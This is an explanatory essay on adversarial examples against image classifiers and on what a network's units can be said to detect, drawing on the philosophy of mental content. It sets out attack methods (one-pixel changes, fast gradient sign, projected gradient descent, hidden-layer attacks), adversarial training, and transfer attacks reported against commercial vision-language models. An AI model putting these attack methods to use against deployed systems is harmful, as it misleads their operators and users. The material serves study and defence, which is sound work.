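# Adversarial examples, shortcut learning and what a classifier's units detect

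## What does it mean to say that a unit in a network detects dogs?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each name on a fixed list, such as cat, dog or ship. Its answer is the name with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer has adjusted using many labelled pictures. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) took three such networks and searched for pictures in which changing a single pixel would change the answer. They could change the answer from "cat" to "dog" fairly easily, but hardly ever to "automobile". In a cat picture altered to get the answer "dog", a person still sees a cat, with a stray dot, but the network gives "dog" the highest of its ten scores.

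When any wrong answer counted as a success, changing one pixel was enough for 64 to 73 per cent of pictures in a noisy version of the test set, depending on the network, and for 23 to 35 per cent in a stricter test on the original pictures. Researchers call an input an adversarial example if someone has deliberately altered it slightly so that a network's answer changes but a person's does not. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that the problem remains after more than a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

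People call the part of the network that produces the dog score a dog detector. But it can give a high score to an altered picture of a cat and a low score to a picture of a real dog in an unusual place. One reaction is to keep the name and call these cases errors. Another is to say that this part only turns pixel values into a number and was never a dog detector, and that the altered cat picture is one of the inputs for which the number is high. Philosophers of mind have a similar, long-running dispute about whether psychology should describe a mental state by what is inside the head or partly by what lies outside it. The questions here are how far the label "dog" fits what the network computes, and whether the failures are a reason to describe its states by their inner workings alone, when the aim is to explain and predict what it will do with pictures unlike those it was trained on.

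### From pixels to a dog score

A classifier's input is an array of whole numbers between 0 and 255. The pictures that Su and colleagues altered come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 3,072 numbers in total.

Krishna (2026), in *Image Classification*, a university lecture, shrinks the calculation to four pixels and three names. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. Each name has one weight per pixel and one added constant, and for dog the sum is

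1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

Cat has different weights and gets −96.8. Ship's score falls between cat's and dog's, so the answer is dog. The weights are illustrative, but real networks do the same arithmetic at a much larger scale. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, such as turning negative values into zero. Each layer's results are the next layer's inputs. A unit is any element whose value the network computes from the picture. It may be an output score, a single neuron in a hidden layer (one between input and output), or a direction in a layer's activations, which is a fixed weighted mix of several neurons' values.

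Training sets a network's weights automatically by lowering the loss, a measure of how badly the network did. In an example from the slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, a picture of a cat gets a score of 3.2 for cat and scores of 5.1 and −1.7 for two other labels. Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities of 0.13 for cat, 0.87 for the leading wrong label and almost nothing for the other. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, here 2.04. A probability of 1 for cat would have given a loss of 0. Training averages the loss over all the labelled pictures and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

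That procedure doesn't specify muzzles or paws. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) stress that ears and tails are no more useful to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

Which patterns predict the label depends on where the pictures came from. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which images and their labels occur in the source of the training data, for example how often dogs appear, how often they are on grass, and how often they face the camera. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used cat and dog photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, but excluded pet pictures with large green lawns or fields because almost all of them showed dogs. In that source a lawn is good evidence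 for "dog", so a network can lower its loss by using the lawn as well as by using the animal.

A picture is out of distribution if it comes from a source with different probabilities from the training source, such as a collection of photographs taken at beaches. Ordinary testing does not include such pictures. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, all from the same source, so a high test score is evidence about how the network will do on more images from that source.

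### Who gives a unit its name

An output unit gets its name from the people who labelled the data. In CIFAR-10, a list kept outside the network gives class 5 the name "dog", and the dog unit is whichever output training matches with label 5.

A network's "dog" response can depend on the experimenters' choices. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them as specific as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", and none for dogs in general. Elsayed and colleagues wanted a class that ordinary people would recognise, so they merged some of the specific classes into a broader one. They therefore built the "dog" response in their experiment from many of the network's outputs.

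A hidden unit has no preassigned label, so researchers name it after what it responds to, for instance by collecting the pictures on which its value is highest. On this basis they often describe the early layers of an image classifier as edge detectors and the later ones as sensitive to parts of objects. Landau and Keren (2026) use this description as a standard illustration in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Early work suggested that single neurons might stand for attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Many researchers now look instead for directions spread over many neurons.

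The name "dog" on an output unit at least describes what the unit was trained to detect, however well the training worked, while on a hidden unit it is a hypothesis that someone formed from a sample of pictures.

### Three descriptions of the same unit

Saying that a unit "detects dogs" describes it by a distal property, a property of the things in the world that a picture is of. The proximal input is the array of pixel values that the network receives. Between the dog and the pixels, light bounces off the animal, passes through a lens and falls on a sensor, and software turns the sensor's readings into a file. Landau and Keren retell an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor about the same gap in the case of brains. The dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all lie on the causal path to a brain state, so causation alone does not show that the state is about the dog.

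Even the distal property is a little uncertain for an altered picture, because no camera took it. Elsayed and colleagues assume that a small change does not affect the true class, so the altered picture still counts as a cat if people labelled the original photograph a cat.

We can also label a unit by the proximal patterns that excite it, which may differ between units with the same distal label. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) used two networks with CIFAR-10 images, one that distinguished cats from dogs and another that distinguished planes from dogs. It altered images step by step to raise each network's dog score. This produced dog heads and faces for the cat-and-dog network, but whole dogs, with bodies and legs, for the plane-and-dog network. That makes sense if legs help distinguish a dog from a plane but do little to distinguish it from a cat. The evidence is thin, because it comes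 from a handful of starting images and people judged the results by eye, but it shows how two units called "dog units" can respond to different patterns.

A list of patterns that excite a unit covers only some of its possible inputs. The unit's intrinsic function is the whole mapping from every possible input to the unit's value, and the network's architecture (the layout of its layers) and weights determine it completely. For the four-pixel dog unit, this function is the sum given earlier, with variables in place of the pixel values, and it covers all 256⁴ possible pictures, about 4.3 billion. Despite the unit's name, a blank white square gets the maximum dog score, as does any other picture whose first three pixels are pure white, because none of the dog weights is negative.

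Nobody could write out the function by listing its value for every possible picture of realistic size. Krishna estimates that there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible black-and-white pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, compared with about 10⁹⁷ elementary particles in the visible universe. A computer that has the weights can calculate the unit's value for any single picture, but this doesn't give a person a description they could use to predict which pictures will excite the unit.

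A hidden neuron's own weights determine only how it combines the values from the previous layer. The function it computes from the *pixels* also depends on all the earlier layers, so the same neuron with the same weights would compute something else in another network. That function is intrinsic to the network, or at least to the part that feeds into the neuron, so an exact duplicate for this purpose has to be a duplicate of the network and not just of the neuron.

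### Narrow, broad and merely narrower

Philosophers call a thing's properties intrinsic if they do not depend on its surroundings, and relational if they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* uses the example of a penny. The penny's shape is intrinsic but being in someone's pocket is not, because an exact duplicate must have the same shape but could be anywhere.

The same test separates narrow descriptions of a network from broad ones. A description is narrow if any exact duplicate of the network would share it, whatever the duplicate's surroundings or history, and broad if it depends partly on either. The intrinsic function is narrow. "The output that training matched with pictures of dogs" is broad, because a duplicate could in principle exist without any training, if someone typed in random numbers that, by a very unlikely coincidence, matched the network's.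 Whether "detects dogs" is narrow or broad is less obvious. The usual reason for calling such descriptions broad is a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975.

Putnam argued that what is inside a speaker does not settle what the speaker's words refer to. He imagined a Twin Earth that is the same as Earth, with a duplicate of every inhabitant, except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell XYZ from H₂O. Oscar on Earth and his twin are identical inside, and both say "water", but according to Putnam, Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his twin's refers to XYZ.

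Other philosophers soon extended the argument from words to thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes critics of the argument who hold that the twins mean the same thing, and reports that people's intuitions about such cases varied in studies.

Putnam's thought experiment can be adapted to networks. Suppose two classifiers have identical weights, and the second was trained in a country where the animals in the pictures looked exactly like dogs but belonged to an unrelated species. The two would give the same scores for every possible picture. If Putnam's reasoning carries over, the first detects dogs, the second detects something else, and "detects dogs" is a broad description.

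The number of kinds of unit in these examples depends on individuation, the rule by which states count as the same kind or different kinds. If we classify units by distal label, the dog units of the cat-and-dog and plane-and-dog networks are the same kind, and those of the twin classifiers are different kinds. Classifying by intrinsic function reverses both results, so neither rule is just a finer version of the other. Individualism is the view that psychology should individuate states so that exact duplicates share them. Fodor defended it in the 1980s by arguing that duplicates have the same causal powers, and Tyler Burge has been its best-known opponent.

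It is easy to confuse "narrow" in this sense with "narrower" in the everyday sense of applying to fewer or odder things. "Chesapeake Bay retriever" is narrower than "dog" and every bit as broad, because the twin classifier has never had anything to do with retrievers either. The opposite can happen too. The description "clear, colourless, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes" fits both H₂O and XYZ, so it takes in more than "water" does, and yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it as a candidate for the narrow content that Oscar and his twin share. (It may fail as a candidate, since "liquid", "sky" and "lake" could turn out to be broad themselves.)

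This confusion leads people to misinterpret experiments, because they treat evidence that a label is wrong as evidence that the right description is narrow. Suppose an experiment shows that a dog unit responds to fur on any animal. "Fur detector" is then probably a better label than "dog detector", but fur is a property of animals in the world, so the new label is as distal as the old one.

Some proximal descriptions are narrow and others are not. "Gives a high value whenever the first three pixels are bright" is narrow because it follows from the function alone. "Responds most strongly to these fifty training pictures" is not, because it also depends on which pictures were in the training set.

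### Two meanings of "feature"

Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a component of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and what it represents the content. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses the word in the content sense when it gives "cat ears" and "human face" as examples of features.

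Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers. This is closer to the vehicle sense, since every unit computes such a function, but it is broader, because it also includes functions that no unit of a given network computes. They remark that one could construct a function that captures how furry an image is. That function is different from the fur on the animal, because it gives a number for every array of pixels, including the vast majority that look like static.

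Someone who asks whether a network has a "dog feature" may therefore be asking either of two questions. The first is whether the activation of some neuron or direction rises and falls with the presence of dogs in a given set of pictures, which researchers can measure. The second is whether that neuron or direction *represents* dogs. Answering this also requires a theory of what determines a representation's content, and Williams and colleagues leave open whether content depends on a vehicle's relation to its inputs, to the network's behaviour, to the training examples or to other vehicles.

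## How can an invisible change to an image make a dog unit fire?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a classifier that does well on new pictures can mislabel a picture after a change too small to see, even though so small a change cannot turn a car into something else. They picked photographs at random and searched by computer for nearly identical pictures that AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, would label "ostrich". Every altered picture in their published examples got that label. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps a pixel value can take. They reported success for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and named these altered pictures "adversarial examples".

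Random changes did far less damage, so the direction of a change mattered much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, and a network still got 51 per cent of them right. Changes chosen by the search were about a sixteenth as large and brought its accuracy to zero.

### The search in symbols

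Write a picture as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The loss L(x, t) is low when the network gives label t a high probability. In training, the pictures stay fixed and the weights change. In an attack, the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. To get the answer t for a picture that looks like x, the attacker solves this problem:

minimise L(x′, t) over all x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

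Here i indexes all the numbers in the picture, and x′ must be a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1. To make a dog unit fire, the attacker sets t to "dog" and starts from a photograph of something else.

That is a targeted change, because the attacker has chosen the wrong answer in advance. An untargeted change is easier, because any wrong label will do. The attacker maximises L(x′, y), where y is the correct label. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) shows three targeted changes to one photograph of a peacock. The network labels the altered copies a scorpion, a toaster and a Rottweiler, though each copy still looks like the peacock.

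The limit ε is the most that any single number in the image may change. With ε = 4/255, the usual limit in ImageNet tests, each value can go up or down by at most four steps out of 255. For the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, the usual limit is 8/255. Such a limit is an imperfect test of whether a person would still give the same answer, since Elsayed and colleagues found that altered pictures can sway people who see them only briefly. The size of a change can also be measured in other ways. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong answer and looked for the change with the smallest total squared size that would produce it, while the one-pixel attack limits how many pixels may change but not by how much. Robustness figures are therefore hard to interpret without the type and size of the limit.

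The search takes little compute. Training uses a procedure that calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and the same procedure works for pixels. In a method called projected gradient descent, the attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that lowers L(x′, t), pulls any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit, and repeats.

### Why small changes add up

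Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to nearly every test picture, much as there is a fraction close to every number on a line. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like plain weighted sums of many inputs.

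Take a unit that really is a weighted sum. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, so it has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 2/255 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these tiny moves pushes the unit's value up, and together they shift it by

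150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18.

Now move each input by the same 2/255, but toss a coin for the direction. About half of the moves push the value up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift that remains is

√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003.

The square root appears because the variances of independent random steps add. If each of n steps has size s, the variance of their sum is ns², so the sum's typical size is s√n. When all the steps go the same way, the sum is sn. The chosen change therefore has √n times the effect of the random one, or about 388 times for 150,528 inputs.

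The shift of 1.18 depends on the weight of 0.001, which is only illustrative. The ratio of 388 doesn't depend on that choice, though it would be somewhat smaller if the weights were unequal in size. A shift of 1.18 would matter in a real classifier, because adding it to the dog score multiplies dog's odds against any other label by *e* to the power of 1.18, or about 3.3. Doubling ε to 4/255 raises that factor to more than 10, even if the attacker does nothing to lower the score of the correct label.

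A deep network has no single list of weights from pixels to score. Goodfellow and colleagues used the slope of the loss at the original picture in its place, and took one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

∇ₓL is the list of slopes, one per pixel value, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. This is called the fast gradient sign method. Its best-known example starts from a photograph of a panda. After one step with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, the network GoogLeNet labelled the photograph a gibbon.

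If the explanation is right, truly linear classifiers should be vulnerable too, and they are. A linear model that misclassified 1.6 per cent of handwritten 3s and 7s got 99 per cent wrong after the same kind of step. The limit was much larger, at 0.25, but the digits were still readable. Training with random noise should also be a poor defence, because the noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of the same size, and it still got 86 to 90 per cent of the altered digits wrong, about as many as a network trained without noise.

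Later measurements count against the strict version of this account. A network that turns negative values into zero is made of many linear pieces joined at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the original and altered pictures usually lie on different pieces, and that there are more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. So the gibbon score doesn't usually rise at a constant rate as the panda picture is altered. This doesn't invalidate the arithmetic, because the score can change slope many times and still rise for most of the way. The linear account seems more reliable as an explanation of why very small changes can be enough than as a description of what a deep network does between the two pictures.

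### The same altered picture works on other networks

An image altered to fool one network can also fool another trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. The second network misclassified 5.9 per cent of the digits altered to fool the first, against 2.4 per cent for random noise of the same size. That is a small effect, but when they enlarged the changes from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network got 43 per cent wrong, while random noise of that size caused only 2.7 per cent errors. A third network, with a different number of neurons but trained on the same half as the first, got 98 per cent of the digits with enlarged changes wrong.

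An altered image that fools one network often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. An attacker who can't see a network's weights can therefore build altered images using their own network and try them on the hidden one.

The linear account offers a reason why a change that fools one network can fool others. If the direction of the change is what matters, any network whose slopes point roughly the same way will respond to it, and networks that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by altering digits to fool a deep network and giving them to a plain linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. For a third kind of model, built to respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3 per cent. The researchers accepted that linearity could not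 account for all of the shared mistakes. Rival explanations attribute them to non-robust features, which are real but fragile patterns in the data that separate networks all learn, or to superposition, in which features crowded into one layer interfere with each other.

### Attacks on hidden layers

All of these attacks aim at the network's final answer. It would be natural to hope that the hidden layers still register the peacock correctly and that only the last step goes wrong. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that an attacker can aim at a hidden layer directly. Their method needs two pictures, a source x and a "guide" g. Write φₖ(x) for the list of activations that x produces at layer k. The attacker solves this problem:

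minimise ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(g)‖² over all x′ within the limit around x.

The search is for a picture that looks like the source image to a person but gives the rest of the network nearly the same input as the guide image would. It uses no labels. In one demonstration, the source was a photograph of a car and the guide was a photograph of a dog called Max. The altered picture still looks like the car, but its activations are almost identical to those of the photograph of Max.

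Sabour and colleagues ran the attack on 100 random pairs, at a late layer with 4,096 neurons and a limit of 10/255. The network gave the altered picture the guide's label in 95 cases and never gave it the source's label. In 71 of the cases, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training pictures, so the altered picture's activations did not look unusual. A direction in that layer named "dog" because it was high for pictures like Max would therefore also be high, or close to it, for the altered picture of the car. Attacks that aim only to change the network's answer also change the hidden layers' activations, though less completely. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that they move a picture's late-layer activations away from those of its original class and towards those of the target class.

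The linear account explains this attack poorly. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the search could reduce the distance to the guide's activations only to about 80 per cent of its starting value. With the real network, it could reduce the distance to half or less at most layers. The attack also worked about as well at the late layer of an untrained network with random weights, which suggests that the architecture is part of the cause. The attack often failed on low-resolution pictures and hand-drawn characters unless the changes were large enough to see.

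### Training against the attack

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which means training on pictures altered to be as hard as possible within the limit. In symbols, with θ for the weights and δ for the change:

minimise over θ the average, over training pictures, of the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

In practice, the computer works on the maximum first. For each training picture, it searches for the change that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered picture and repeats the search, because a different change may be worst for the new weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justified this alternation with a classic theorem of optimisation. For smooth functions, a small step in the weights that follows the loss downhill at the worst change also lowers the worst-case loss.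 This justification depends on the search finding the worst change, which it can fail to do.

When a linear unit is trained on altered images, the worst change always shifts its output in the wrong direction by ε times the sum of the sizes of its weights, which was 1.18 in the worked example. Thousands of tiny weights that each help a little on ordinary pictures now add up to a large shift, and training can lower the loss by shrinking them. In an early trial, Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of training to cut a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but its average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4 per cent.

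The defence often multiplies training computation by five to ten, according to *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), because each training step contains a search. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained models scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average than ordinary models of the same design.

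### How robust are the best systems now?

Bunzel's models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same set of strong attacks. Its newest entry dates from 2024, so its top scores may no longer be the best achieved. Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, with a version they trained adversarially from the start. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best.

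| System | Pictures and limit | Correct, unaltered | Correct, under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's best | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |
| RobustBench's best | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |
| Ordinary CLIP | ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.6% | 0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.8% | 60.0% | Wang and colleagues |

The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison get 99.5 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 91.0 per cent on ImageNet. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list a robust ImageNet classifier with almost the same scores as the leaderboard's best, 79.7 and 62.3 per cent. They found that such robustness did not lead to human-like categories.

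Ordinary CLIP also collapses under attack on tasks other than classification. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), its success at finding the right caption for a picture fell from 86.0 to 0.4 per cent at a limit of only 2/255. The weakness carries over to larger systems that use CLIP to process pictures. According to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, fails almost completely at 8/255 with ordinary CLIP but holds up better with adversarially trained versions. Adversarial training on more data also seems to help. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained adversarially on web-scale data resisted attacks better than those trained that way on ImageNet alone.

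Companies keep the weights of commercial models secret, so attackers make altered images using open models and rely on transfer, meaning that the same images also fool the commercial ones. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered 100 pictures this way, each time trying to make the commercial model describe a different, chosen photograph. They counted the attack as successful in 97 per cent of cases for GPT-5, 85 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates were 93, 81 and 64 per cent when they sent no trial questions to the model under attack. These rates need careful reading because the limit on the change to each pixel was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet classifiers, and the test for success was lenient. Only 22 per cent of GPT-5's descriptions contained all three keywords for the chosen scene, although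 91 per cent contained at least one.

Some models are much easier to attack than others. Among small open models in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded about 2 per cent of the time on one and more than 45 per cent on another. There are also signs that newer generations are harder to attack. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attack that alters both picture and text succeeded about 69 per cent of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33 and 47 per cent of the time on their GPT-5 counterparts.

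### What else excites the unit

For ordinary classifiers, the search almost always succeeds. Bastounis and colleagues say the vulnerability exists in all convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers for many years, and for almost any image. Part of the reason may be geometric. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial dataset simple enough for proofs and showed that even a small rate of ordinary errors forces the average distance to the nearest error to be small, whatever the model. In very many dimensions, a region can take up a tiny share of the space and still pass close to most points in it. The proof does not carry over directly to photographs, which are not spread out like the points in that dataset, but it shows how errors can be both rare and close by.

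Adversarial training makes these points rarer but doesn't eliminate them. With changes of up to 4/255, the robust classifier that Reznik and colleagues list misclassifies about 22 of every 100 pictures it would otherwise get right. That figure counts any wrong answer, and fewer of those pictures could be turned into "dog" in particular. Inputs that look like nothing can also activate units. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network 1,000 arrays of random static. The network put more than half of its probability on a single label for 93.4 per cent of them, and about half of those labels were "frog".

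An ordinary network's dog unit therefore responds strongly to most photographs of dogs. For almost any other photograph, it also responds strongly to some images that differ from it by only a few brightness steps, though a random change of that size would hardly ever produce one of them.

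## Do classifiers use real patterns that people cannot see?

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many attacks work by adding faint patterns that really are more common in photographs of dogs than in other photographs. On their account, the network also uses these patterns when it classifies an ordinary photograph of a dog correctly. Their main evidence is that a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from training pictures that all look mislabelled to people. Other attacks might only exploit arbitrary quirks that training left in the network, in which case the altered pictures that excite a dog unit might have nothing in common with dogs.

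### Useful features and robust features

The definitions are for two classes. Write y = +1 for dog and y = −1 for cat. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature f so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. More exactly, it is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images and labels from the training distribution. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, this average is the correlation between the feature and the label.

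A useful feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[minimum of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] ≥ γ.

A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images. But an attacker can change the images, within set limits, so that the feature's correlation with the correct label becomes negative on average and it points to the wrong class.

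Whether a function f is useful or robust depends on more than f itself. A function that responds to lawns can be useful in ImageNet and useless among beach photographs. Robustness depends on which changes are allowed, and researchers usually allow changes that people wouldn't notice. That is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon". Two identical networks compute the same features, but a feature could be useful for one and useless for the other if they get their pictures from different places. Describing f by its values is therefore narrow, while calling it useful is broad because that also depends on where the pictures come from.

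Ordinary training rewards a feature's usefulness, whether or not an attacker could reverse it.

### A thousand weak pixels

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial case to show how much a classifier can gain from fragile evidence. Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, and each pixel's value is 0.1 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 54 per cent of the time.

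The sum of all 1,000 pixels, however, has the right sign about 99.9 per cent of the time. For a dog, the sum averages 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, and its noise has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 31.6. The sign is wrong only if the noise is more than 3.16 standard deviations in the wrong direction.

If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.2, a fifth of its normal noise, against the label, each pixel's average for a dog falls from 0.1 to −0.1 and the sum's average falls from 100 to −100. The sum is then wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time, and its usefulness, in the scaled units of the definitions, falls from 0.95 to −0.95. If the attacker could move each pixel by only 0.05, the sum would still be right about 94 per cent of the time, and the same feature would count as robust.

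Tsipras and colleagues add one reliable pixel, which equals the label 95 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise. Its usefulness is 0.90, a little below that of the sum, but an attack of 0.2 lowers it only to 0.70. A classifier that uses this pixel alone is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack. A classifier can do better on ordinary pictures only by also using the weak pixels, which makes it vulnerable to the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that accuracy under this attack is at most 19 times the error rate on ordinary pictures. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures therefore gets at most 19 per cent under attack, and one that is 96 per cent accurate gets at most 76 per cent.

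More training data wouldn't help, because the trade-off comes from the distribution itself. The classifier isn't at fault either, since the sum is close to the best possible rule for these pictures. Photographs may not force this trade-off, though. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar artificial case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one.

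### Filtering the training pictures

Nobody can list the features of real photographs and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as filters instead.

They started with an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 training picture x, they altered another randomly chosen training picture step by step until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last hidden layer. They gave the result x's label. This is similar to the attack by Sabour and colleagues that copies a guide image's activations, but the change can be as large as necessary. With an adversarially trained network, the result looks broadly like x. Because the starting picture was random, anything left over from it is unrelated to the label on average. Only features that the adversarially trained network uses should still help predict the label, and those are mostly robust.

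They then trained a new network on this "robustified" dataset, with no attacks during training. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The pictures in this control dataset mostly still looked like their random starting points.

| Training method and pictures | Correct, unaltered | Correct, limit 0.25 | Correct, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
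| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The limits here apply to the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. If an attacker spread a change of length 0.5 evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each would move by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

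Ordinary training on different pictures produced a much less fragile network, so the fragility comes partly from the data. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) call this a counterexample to any theory in which some standard part of training makes networks vulnerable regardless of the dataset.

The robustness may be smaller than the table suggests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues made their own robustified pictures and used a stronger set of attacks. In one test, where the attacks could change each number in a picture by at most 4/255, accuracy was 12.4 per cent. They concluded that filtering the data is not enough to make a network robust.

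### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

In the central experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the fragile patterns matched the labels. They took a training picture x with label y, chose a different label t, and changed x slightly so that an ordinary trained network classified it as t. They then added the altered picture to the new set with the label t. After doing this for the whole collection, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

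In the random-target version, they picked t at random for each picture. In the fixed-target version, t was always the label after the picture's original one in CIFAR-10's list, which has deer, dog and frog in a row. Every training picture labelled "dog" therefore looked like a deer, and every picture of a dog was labelled "frog".

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
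| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect, and 118 of the 203 are dogs. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret, because its ten classes are equally common and guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

The fixed-target result is remarkable because the training labels did not match what the pictures visibly showed. A network that learned "things that look like deer are dogs" would misclassify every deer in the test. This network was never trained on a picture of a dog labelled "dog", yet it correctly classified 43.7 per cent of the ordinary test photographs across the ten classes. Only the small changes made by the attack linked the training pictures to their labels in a way that could help on the test.

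This shouldn't have happened if the attack had merely exploited a quirk of the first network. The new network would have learned to rely on the quirk, which wouldn't have helped it classify ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues checked whether the new network had also learned from the visible content. They scored it against shifted test labels, so that "dog" was the right answer for a deer, and it got 16.2 per cent. They also remade the training set using an adversarially trained network to choose the changes. The results reversed, and a network trained on this set got 5.8 per cent with the correct labels and 65.5 per cent with the shifted ones. When the altered pictures contained few useful fragile patterns, the network learned the visible ones.

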